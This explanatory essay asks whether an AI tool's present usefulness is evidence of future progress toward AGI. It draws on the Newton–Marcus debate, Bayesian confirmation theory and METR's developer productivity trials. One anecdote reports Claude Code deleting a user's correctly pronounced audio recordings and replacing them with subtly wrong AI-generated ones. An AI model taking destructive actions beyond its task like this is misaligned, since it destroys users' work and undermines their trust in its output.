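# Whether an AI Model's Present Usefulness Is Evidence About How It Will Improve

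## The argument from usefulness and the reply to it

The argument from usefulness is that because artificial intelligence (AI) tools are valuable today, AI will soon be far more capable. In the last days of 2025, for example, technology commentators on X began to agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, had arrived. Their reason, as RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) recounts, was a series of updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had started to finish complex tasks far more reliably and with less supervision. Critics reply that a tool can be useful even if forecasts about its successors are wrong.

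### The vocabulary

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict text and then usually gets further training in following instructions and carrying out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Scaling means improving these models by using more computation and data, in training or in use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models.

Benchmark scores are hard to picture, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, converts them into human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an engineer around five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later,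 was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

AGI has no agreed definition. RealClearBooks defines it as programs that match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks. In March 2025, the journalist Max Read collected other definitions. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, described it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can do. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly defined it as a system that can generate about $100 billion in profits. That would measure AGI by its usefulness. A chatbot that made enough money would qualify, so most of the difference between a valuable tool and AGI would disappear by definition.

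### The argument and the reply in steps

Stated in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The tool is valuable now. People save time with it, do better work with it or pay for it.
2. It became valuable by improving. Earlier versions were much less use.
3. So it will go on improving, perhaps as far as AGI.

The claims about the present and the past are often easy to support. In early 2025 a colleague used an LLM to make a hot-tub maintenance app for Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, and Newton gave up on the app within days. About a year later he built a personal website with Claude Code in little more than an hour and cancelled a hosting subscription of almost $200 a year. He describes both projects in *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, where he discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noticed the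 same change, saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The argument is missing two premises. Inferring future improvement from past improvement requires assuming that whatever drove the earlier gains will keep driving them. Inferring AGI also requires assuming that this kind of improvement leads to it. Passenger jets are valuable and became so through decades of improvement, yet they cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s.

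The reply starts from that gap:

1. A tool's value is a fact about what it does at present.
2. A forecast is a claim about what later systems will do.
3. The same present value fits both fast further improvement and a plateau, a lasting slowdown after which capability rises little.
4. So a person can accept the value and reject the forecast without contradiction.

The reply is logically right, but usefulness can make a forecast more probable without proving it. The reply also applies to sceptics who argue from present failures, because a failure is a fact about the present too. Some poor tools improve and others don't. David Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, gives the example of Shotspotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. He writes that police departments spent millions on it, believing it would inevitably improve, but that its error rates never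 fell far enough for anyone to rely on it. By contrast, early LLMs were bad at arithmetic, and people who took that as a permanent limit were wrong.

### Usefulness, capability and trajectory

Usefulness is the value people get from a tool in real work. Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Trajectory is the future path of capability. The argument from usefulness draws a conclusion about trajectory from present usefulness, usually without examining capability.

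A model can be highly capable but only modestly useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. In a more extreme case, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of LLMs, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but he also quoted with approval a remark that it does not help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

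A tool can also become more useful because the ordinary software around its model improves, even if the model changes little. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written in April 2026, Marcus gave Claude Code that title but denied that scaling deserved the credit. He pointed to a file of 3,167 lines of conventional, rule-based code at its centre. If he is right, the tool's success is weak evidence about what more data and computation will bring. Karpathy instead credited the models' higher quality and greater persistence on long tasks. The timing favours Karpathy's explanation, since Newton traces the new wave of interest to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But the surrounding software plainly contributes something, and we cannot tell how much from the tool's usefulness alone.

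### Four parts of a forecast

"AI will keep improving" combines predictions about whether capability will keep rising, how fast it will rise, the level at which the present method will stop yielding gains, and which abilities will eventually arrive, often by what date.

Evidence about one of these may be worthless for another. METR's measurements are good evidence on direction and recent pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's update put the longest tasks AI could finish at about a human work week, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months. These findings don't show where the ceiling is, because growth towards a limit can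 look exponential until the limit is near. Marcus gives the example of babies, who double in size every month or two at first but don't keep doing so.

Claims about the endpoint need their own evidence too. Faisal also reports that no model met METR's bar on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer, so a steep trend on one kind of task did not show how far the models would get on another. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more generally in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that strong benchmark results differ from the real-world flexibility that people have historically meant by general intelligence.

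People can therefore agree completely about an achievement and still disagree about where AI will end up. Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a marvel that carried over to little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects the methods to work on anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

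Even if LLMs stall, some other approach may still reach AGI. Forecasts about the AI business are also separate from forecasts about the technology. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, and argues that even improving systems may not improve fast enough to repay the trillions that investors are putting in. A crash in AI shares would therefore not prove that the technology had plateaued.

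### Newton and Marcus, December 2024

A public dispute at the end of 2024 shows how easily people confuse these questions. It began on 5 December, when Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. The article divided critics of AI into those who think, in his words, that it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is real and dangerous. Newton sided with the second group. By "real" he meant that AI was a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry.

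Newton offered three kinds of evidence for that. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in the following year, and Newton thought such companies were usually right, though they sometimes misjudged a whole sector. He gave the most weight to a list of things AI had done in 2024. AI had halved customers' losses from scams at an Australian bank, reproduced the lost voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS, and pieced together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh. Newton kept a file of such stories, which grew faster as the year went on. He concluded from it that AI would transform human life, perhaps radically, and that the companies "might actually succeed in what they are trying to build".

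Newton also noted that Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and that by 2023 GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Newton argued that sceptics were focusing on what AI did worst while practitioners were improving the best it could do.

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, calling the two camps a false dichotomy. He argued that a person can doubt that scaling LLMs will produce AGI, doubt the business model, and still think the tools are powerful, unreliable and dangerous, since even a stupid system can produce propaganda. He wrote that of course AI is real, that coders use LLMs a lot, and that AGI will come, though not soon and not without new ideas. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he said that few sceptics denied the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022, and that the question was whether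 improvement would continue at the same pace. As evidence that it would not, he cited Google's Gemini 2, which had moved from 34.3 to 35.1 on one benchmark.

Set against the four parts of a forecast, the two positions look like this:

| | Newton in Platformer | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Models are far more honest and helpful than two years ago | AI will definitely improve; generative AI may or may not |
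| Pace | No rate given; the newest model is "not radical, exponential progress" | Gains are already smaller than in 2020–2022 |
| Ceiling | Nobody knows whether LLMs can reach superintelligence | Scaling alone will not take LLMs to AGI |
| Endpoint | The companies might succeed; no date | AGI will come, but not soon |

The table shows less conflict than the essays do. Newton's list was a good answer to people who deny that AI has any real uses. Such people exist, and Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper describing the technology critic Ed Zitron in roughly those terms. But the list did not rebut Marcus, who already accepted that AI has real uses. The educator Benjamin Riley objected, in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, that Newton had misjudged both who the sceptics were and what they believed.

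Newton and Marcus also used "AI" differently. Newton said at the start that he meant generative AI and the LLMs behind it. Marcus suspected that some items on the list came from special-purpose systems, which would make them evidence that AI is useful but not evidence about scaling LLMs. He did not go through the list to check. Marcus, in turn, was unfair to treat Newton as a cheerleader for the optimists, since Newton had written that no one knew whether LLMs would reach superintelligence. Newton claimed that they might, and that people should plan for it. Marcus agreed about the planning. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason to start at once.

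Newton and Marcus did disagree directly on one point. Newton took GPT-4's success on the old prompts as a sign that the models were overcoming their weaknesses. Marcus replied that companies may have trained newer models on those examples, and that the models often failed when someone varied the wording slightly. Because this dispute is about capability, new test questions can settle it, but more reports from satisfied users can't.

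By 2026 Newton and Marcus were closer to agreeing about AI's usefulness, but they still disagreed about its future. Newton described himself as a believer in Claude Code, and Marcus ranked it above everything since the LLM. But in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus still predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

### Routes from usefulness to trajectory

Present usefulness could still be evidence about the future of AI in at least five ways. Tools may have become useful through a trend of improvement that will continue. Their success may be progress toward AGI, though the computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees and considers LLMs useful but a dead end. Skill at today's tasks may transfer to new ones, as the entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued using the example of programming. Useful tools may speed up the research that produces their successors. And if some forecasters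 predicted today's tools, their predictions about what comes next may be more credible.

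## How evidence of usefulness changes the probability of a forecast

Each of those routes would make usefulness evidence for a forecast, so it helps to know first how much work evidence can do. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the amount. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability a person gives the hypothesis before learning the evidence. P(E given H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over every hypothesis the person takes seriously. The result is the posterior, the probability the person gives the hypothesis after learning the evidence.

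When two hypotheses compete, P(E) cancels out and a simpler form remains:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* argues that evidence which is true in two possibilities can't distinguish them, so anyone who was twice as confident in one as in the other should stay twice as confident.

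To "confirm" a hypothesis can mean to make it probable or only to make it more probable than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a test for a very rare disease. A positive result raises the probability that the patient has the disease, but the patient may still very likely be healthy. Usefulness could confirm a forecast of AGI in this weaker sense, which is the one that applies to the philosophical results below.

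### A worked example

Suppose someone is considering four hypotheses about the method behind a new AI tool. The method may be weak and never produce much of use. It may produce a useful tool and then plateau. It may improve steadily, or its progress may accelerate.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a useful tool | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak approach | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
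| Useful, then plateau | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.38 |
| Steady progress | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.38 |
| Acceleration | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.19 |

The tool turns out to be useful. The fourth column adds up to 0.475, which is P(E), and dividing each entry by that total gives the posteriors.

The probability of steady progress has nearly doubled. The probability of either steady progress or acceleration has risen from 0.30 to 0.57, so continued improvement is now more likely than not, which fairly supports an optimist's view. But the whole gain came from the drop in the probability of a weak approach, from 0.5 to 0.05, and the probability of a plateau rose just as much as that of steady progress. The odds between those two are still 1 to 1, as they were before anyone tried the tool.

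More evidence of the same kind soon has little effect on the forecast. Each new report of a useful tool moves the probability of the weak approach closer to zero, and the other three hypotheses gain the lost probability in their original proportions. The probability of steady progress therefore can't rise above 0.4, and that of continued improvement can't rise above 0.6, however long a file of success stories like the one Casey Newton kept in 2024 grows. How fast the file grows is a different kind of evidence, because it bears on the pace of progress.

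The probability of continued improvement also depends on which hypotheses a person includes. Someone who overlooks the plateau and considers only the other three hypotheses would give continued improvement a probability of 0.375 at first and 0.92 after the tool proves useful. Any argument that treats AI as either a sham or on course to transform everything makes the same mistake. A sceptic can correct it without new evidence, because adding the plateau lowers the probability of continued improvement from 0.92 to 0.57. Bayes' rule in its basic form doesn't cover adding a new hypothesis, but philosophers have extended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Wenmackers and Romeijn in which some probability moves from each old hypothesis to the new one, while the ratios among the old ones stay the same.

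Progress could have stopped at many levels below a useful tool. The table counts those early plateaus as weak approaches, which is why it can give the plateau the same 0.9 as steady progress. Usefulness nearly rules out the early plateaus, so it is good evidence that the ceiling is at least as high as today's tools. A person's estimate of how much higher the ceiling is still depends on the probabilities they had already given to higher ceilings.

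To tell steady progress from a plateau, a forecaster needs evidence that is more probable under one than under the other. Suppose they learn that progress did not slow down in the past year. If a plateau is coming, the probability of this might be 0.3, because the plateau may not have started yet. Under steady progress it might be 0.7, since even a steady trend can have a bad year. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:3 in favour of steady progress. Reports from satisfied users, however many, would not have moved the odds. METR's measurements of time horizons are real evidence about the rate of improvement.

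### Irrelevant conjunction

Evidence that an AI method works so far usually also raises the probability of the claim that it works so far and will reach AGI, even when the evidence has no bearing on AGI. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking problem, because it involves tacking an extra claim onto a well-supported one.

The problem first arose for the view that evidence confirms any theory that entails it. Sprenger (2020), in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when Arthur Eddington observed that the sun bends starlight, as general relativity had predicted. General relativity combined with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese makes the same prediction, so on this view the observation confirmed that combination too.

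Bayesians have to admit the same thing, but they can say how much confirmation the combination gets. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, count an added claim X as irrelevant when:

P(E given H and X) = P(E given H)

Let H be "this method produces useful tools", X be "this method will reach AGI" and E be the fact that a particular tool is useful. Once we assume that the method produces useful tools, the further assumption that it will reach AGI someday may not make today's tool any more likely to be useful. If so, X is irrelevant in the required sense, and Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that the evidence still confirms H and X together. They also derive how large the gain is:

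gain for (H and X) = P(X given H) × gain for H

The evidence is equally probable under H and under H with X, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor. The combined claim was less probable to begin with, so its probability rises by less.

In the worked example, H covers the three hypotheses under which the tool becomes useful, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.947. If a working method has a one-in-five chance of reaching AGI, the probability that H is true and the method reaches AGI rises from 0.1 to 0.189. This gain of about 0.09 is a fifth of the gain for H. The probability of AGI given a working method stays at 0.2 after the tool appears.

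Whether this counts as confirming the combined claim less depends on how one measures confirmation. The three usual measures give these results:

| Measure | "It works" | "It works and will reach AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior ÷ prior | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Posterior − prior | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood ratio, hypothesis against its denial | 18 | 2.1 |

The evidence confirms the two claims equally on the first measure. *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (2022) raises this as an objection to solutions of this type, and also objects that they only "soften the impact" of a result that still seems wrong. *Confirmation Theory* reports that Nelson Goodman thought we would not ordinarily say that evidence confirms such a combination at all. The choice of measure matters little for the argument about AI, because on any of them the evidence has not changed the chance that a working method reaches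 AGI.

The combined claim has still become more probable. If this method can reach AGI only by first producing useful tools, then "this method will reach AGI" is true exactly when the combined claim is, so its probability has also nearly doubled. Anyone who used to doubt that LLMs could do useful work should now consider AGI through LLMs more likely. Gary Marcus had already granted that the tools work, so hearing it again gives him no reason to raise his estimate.

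An earlier solution by Fitelson required the extra claim to be independent of H as well as of the evidence. The arrival of AGI would not meet this requirement, because it depends partly on whether the method works. Hawthorne and Fitelson dropped the requirement. In their example, H is the claim that a coin is fair. H affects the probability that the second toss will land heads, but once we assume the coin is fair, a head on the first toss does not change that probability.

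Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant conjunction*, extended the problem to evidence against a hypothesis, a version they consider more troublesome. The worked example shows why. If the tool had turned out useless, the probability of "it works" would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.1, a loss of 0.4, and the probability of "it works and will reach AGI" would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.02, a loss of 0.08. Measured by the difference, a bad result counts less against the bolder claim, but only because that claim had less probability to lose.

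All this assumes that the equation defining irrelevance holds, which an optimist can deny. If methods that lead to AGI are more likely to produce useful tools than dead ends are, then P(E given H and X) is higher than P(E given H), and usefulness is direct evidence for AGI. But that premise is a substantial claim about how AI works, and a tool's usefulness does not establish it.

People make a similar mistake when they assume that evidence for a broad forecast is also evidence for each part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a company whose revenues rose in 2019. The news supports the hypothesis that the whole industry grew, which implies that the company's competitor grew too. Yet the news may make the competitor's growth less probable, because the company may have taken its customers. Similarly, success at programming can raise the probability that AI will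 master every office job without raising the probability that it will master contract negotiation, which is part of that forecast.

### "Improves until today, then stops"

Evidence about rates of improvement is also limited, because the same observations can fit hypotheses that make different predictions. This is Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which Sprenger illustrates with emeralds. An object is "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and is first observed later. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

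The counterpart for AI is the hypothesis that the tools improve until today and then stop. It fits every useful tool and every past measurement as well as steady progress does. The finding of no slowdown last year has a probability of 0.7 under both hypotheses. The 7 to 3 odds in the worked example apply only when the alternative to steady progress is a plateau that might already have begun.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date built into it. He argued that someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" could define "green" from those two words and a date, so "green" would look artificial instead. Sharp thresholds are also common in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of water, which changes state at 0 °C. The objection is even weaker in technology, because progress on a particular measure often does stop, as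 it did with the speed of passenger jets. The only arbitrary part of the AI hypothesis is that the change happens today.

Bayesians answer the riddle with priors. According to Sprenger, they accept that the evidence supports both hypotheses about emeralds, but "green" was more plausible to begin with and remains so. He adds that Bayes' rule does not supply the priors, which have to come from theory, past observation and scientific judgment. Some Bayesians allow any priors that are consistent with one another, while others set stricter requirements. An optimist and a sceptic about AI can both apply the rule correctly and still give the same forecast very different probabilities.

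Priors do help in judging forecasts of when a plateau will begin. Suppose a plateau has a prior probability of 0.2 and, if it comes, is equally likely to begin in any of the next twenty years. A plateau that begins this year then has a prior of only 0.01, compared with 0.2 for steady progress. Sceptics who announce every year that progress has just ended are therefore making an improbable claim each time, though the claim that it will end at some point in those twenty years still has a probability of 0.2. Optimists can have the same problem, since a forecast that AI improves steadily until today and then explosively also fits the record perfectly and also needs support from something other than the record.

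### Norton's answer

The philosopher of science John Norton looks for that support in facts about the case at hand. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, begins with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. Chemists rely on the first after testing only a few samples, but nobody should rely on the second. The difference is that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

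Norton concludes that facts about a particular subject, rather than a universal rule, justify inductive inferences about it. He summarizes this as "All induction is local". For example, airliner speeds levelled off because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. An engineer who knew this could forecast speeds better than someone with a longer list of past speeds.

Norton also applies the idea to irrelevant conjunction. Suppose we measure the angles of a triangle and they add up to 180 degrees. If we assume that space has the same curvature everywhere, that result supports Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. A theory that combined Euclid with Freud would also entail the measurement, but the measurement doesn't support Freudian psychology, because the fact about curvature connects it only to the postulate. By the same reasoning, useful tools support a forecast of AGI if some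 fact connects the two.

The term "AI" covers LLMs, systems built for a single purpose and ordinary software with a model inside it, and there is no reason to expect them all to improve alike. In this respect it is more like "wax", which covers substances with different melting points, than "bismuth", which names a single element with one melting point. Even for LLMs alone, we can infer future improvement from present usefulness only if some further fact justifies it. One such fact would be that earlier gains came from more computation and data, that both will keep growing, and that each increase will go on producing similar gains.

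*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) criticizes Norton's theory, arguing that the main disputes about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims, which the facts don't settle. Two people could agree on every fact about computing and still disagree about how much evidence a forecast of AGI requires. Another problem is how anyone knows the licensing facts, since "computation will keep growing" is itself a forecast. Norton thinks this problem is less serious for his theory than for theories built on universal rules. Identifying these facts is still worthwhile in practice, because a forecast of chip production is much easier to check than a forecast of AGI.

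Norton rejects Bayes' rule as a universal rule, but he doesn't object to using it where the facts allow. The two approaches are reasonably compatible here, because Bayes' rule correctly combines the 0.3 and the 0.7 in the worked example, but only knowledge of AI could justify choosing those numbers.

### Old evidence

A person who has already taken a tool's usefulness into account shouldn't count it again. Once they are certain of the evidence E, P(E) is 1, and Bayes' rule leaves their probability unchanged. Readers who expected another article by a happy user of Claude Code have no reason to raise their forecasts when it appears, unless it reports something they did not expect, such as success at a new kind of work.

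Philosophers noticed that this reasoning seems to rule out cases where a known fact should make someone more confident in a theory. In 1915 Albert Einstein worked out that general relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. This is the problem of old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard reply, that Einstein did learn something, namely that his theory entailed the old data. Critics object that Bayesian theory assumes people already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so according to that theory he could not have learned this.

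Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Colin Howson, is to ask what a person would have believed without knowing the evidence. The worked example makes most sense when read this way, as showing how strongly usefulness supports each hypothesis for someone who doesn't yet know whether the tool works. Most people who follow AI learned that some time ago and have already adjusted their beliefs.

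The first reply also applies to AI. Someone may have known for years that LLMs are useful and only now learn that a particular theory of scaling implied it. That discovery can reasonably raise their confidence in the theory, even though the tools have not improved.

### Prediction and after-the-fact fitting

It may also matter whether a theory predicted the useful tools or was devised afterwards to explain them. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. William Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict something surprising by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

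A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports Whewell's view. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, repeats them back and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Their theories fit the 99 results equally well, yet nearly everyone would trust the second person more. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence that the second person has a reliable method.

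But reliable methods can also work from existing data. In Howson's example, an urn holds an unknown mixture of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and uses the draws to estimate the proportion of black tickets. The data support this estimate well even though it was chosen to fit them, because we know how drawing from an urn works. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only when the method does not guard against overfitting, which means matching accidental features of the data that won't recur.

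AI forecasting is less orderly than drawing from an urn. Nobody knows in advance what shape the curve of progress should have, so a forecaster can always find one that fits today's tools and leads to whatever future the forecaster prefers. John Maynard Keynes argued that it makes no difference in itself whether a theory came before or after the evidence, and that predictions look stronger because people who make them in advance usually have some independent reason for them. By this reasoning, a theory invented after Claude Code became popular can still be right, but Claude Code's success is not enough to show it, and the theory's author should be able to offer some other reason to believe it.

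### Evidence that could have gone the other way

If a useful tool raises the probability of a forecast, then a useless one would have had to lower it. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from the rules of probability:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The prior is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely it is, so if one is above the prior, the other must be below it. In the worked example, the probability of steady progress started at 0.2 and rose to 0.38 when the tool proved useful. It would have fallen to 0.04 had the tool been useless. The tool had a 0.475 chance of being useful and a 0.525 chance of being useless, which makes the weighted average 0.2, the same as the prior.

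Yudkowsky uses the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of witch trials to illustrate the mistake of counting every outcome as evidence for the same conclusion. Accusers treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches supposedly tried to appear virtuous. An optimist about AI makes the same mistake by taking every good tool as a sign that AGI is close and every bad one as a sign only that the technology is young. So does a sceptic who treats failures as proof of a permanent limit and successes as tricks. If Newton's website is evidence of fast progress, then the hot-tub app he had abandoned earlier was evidence against it at the time.

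A useful model and a useless one need not change a forecast's probability by the same amount. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will continue to improve. They think a new model has a 90% chance of being useful if they are right and a 50% chance if they are wrong. A useful model should raise their confidence only to 94%, because they expected it, while a useless one should lower it to 64%. Very confident optimists should therefore become only slightly more confident after each success, but much less confident after a failure.

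A technology's early failure to be useful can also be weak evidence about its future. Suppose that, early in its history, optimists give it a 2% chance of producing a useful tool that year and sceptics give it 1%. If no useful tool appears, the likelihood ratio of the optimists' view to the sceptics' is 98 to 99, which should barely change anyone's mind. If one does appear, the odds that the optimists are right double. But optimists can excuse an early failure in this way only if their forecast gave success a low probability that year. If they had promised a useful tool by then, its absence is strong evidence against them.

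## What usefulness shows about capability

Usefulness can be evidence about future capability only if it is evidence about present capability. If people regularly get a job done with a tool, then the model, the surrounding software and the user can together do at least that job. It is harder to tell how much the model contributes, as the dispute over Claude Code showed. Besides the model and the surrounding software, usefulness depends on the tool's price and reliability, the product's design, the user's skill and how an organisation arranges its work.

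When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, usefulness rose while the model's capability barely changed. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review the following year that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what the company already had, and that programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. OpenAI had given the model some extra training in conversation and put it on a free website. ChatGPT's sudden popularity was due mostly to the website, so it was weak evidence of a sudden jump in capability.

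Usefulness can also lag while models improve. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Better models write more code, but much of the benefit can be held up in review until a team changes how it checks code.

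Occasional failures can also undo a lot of good work. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus repeats a story from Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted the correctly pronounced English sounds she had collected for an app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong. Marcus also quotes a programmer friend who thinks tools become more dangerous as they get closer to being right, because people stop checking. If so, a more capable model could be less useful to someone who doesn't check its work.

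### METR's trial of experienced developers

Users are also poor judges of how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

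Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

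Listing the jobs before the coin flip was an important part of the design. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or code changes, and AI can raise both numbers without any more work getting done, by writing wordier code or leading developers to split a job into pieces. Becker and colleagues measured time instead:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Instead, AI increased completion time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, the developers still thought that AI had cut their time by 20%.

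The developers could choose whether to use AI on the jobs where it was allowed. If they had known when it would help, they should have been no slower on average than without it. So the slowdown partly reflects their judgement and isn't a direct measure of the models.

To explain their result, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear on the other ten. The five included the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them, both of which leave an assistant less to contribute. They warned that their result did not show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail to help in this one.

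A participant raised another problem in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. This developer had held back important or daunting jobs from the trial for fear of having to do them without AI, and had also held back large, open-ended ones, where AI might have saved the most time. The developer thought it would be a mistake to still cite the slowdown three months later. People kept citing it, including Marcus, who used the trial in early 2026 against Matt Shumer, who had written that AI could now do the technical side of his job. The trial does support Marcus's point that coders sometimes think they have saved time when they have lost it, but it was no longer good evidence about what the current tools could do.

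### The follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
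| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, so *Vibe Coding* is wrong to describe it as essentially unchanged. But both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task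 had taken them.

Most of these problems would hide a speedup, so METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated how much the missing people and tasks might matter. With assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, it arrived at about 20%, compared with an overall estimate of 6% from METR's data.

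METR decided to change the design and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't pick, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make the most enthusiastic users even less likely to sign up.

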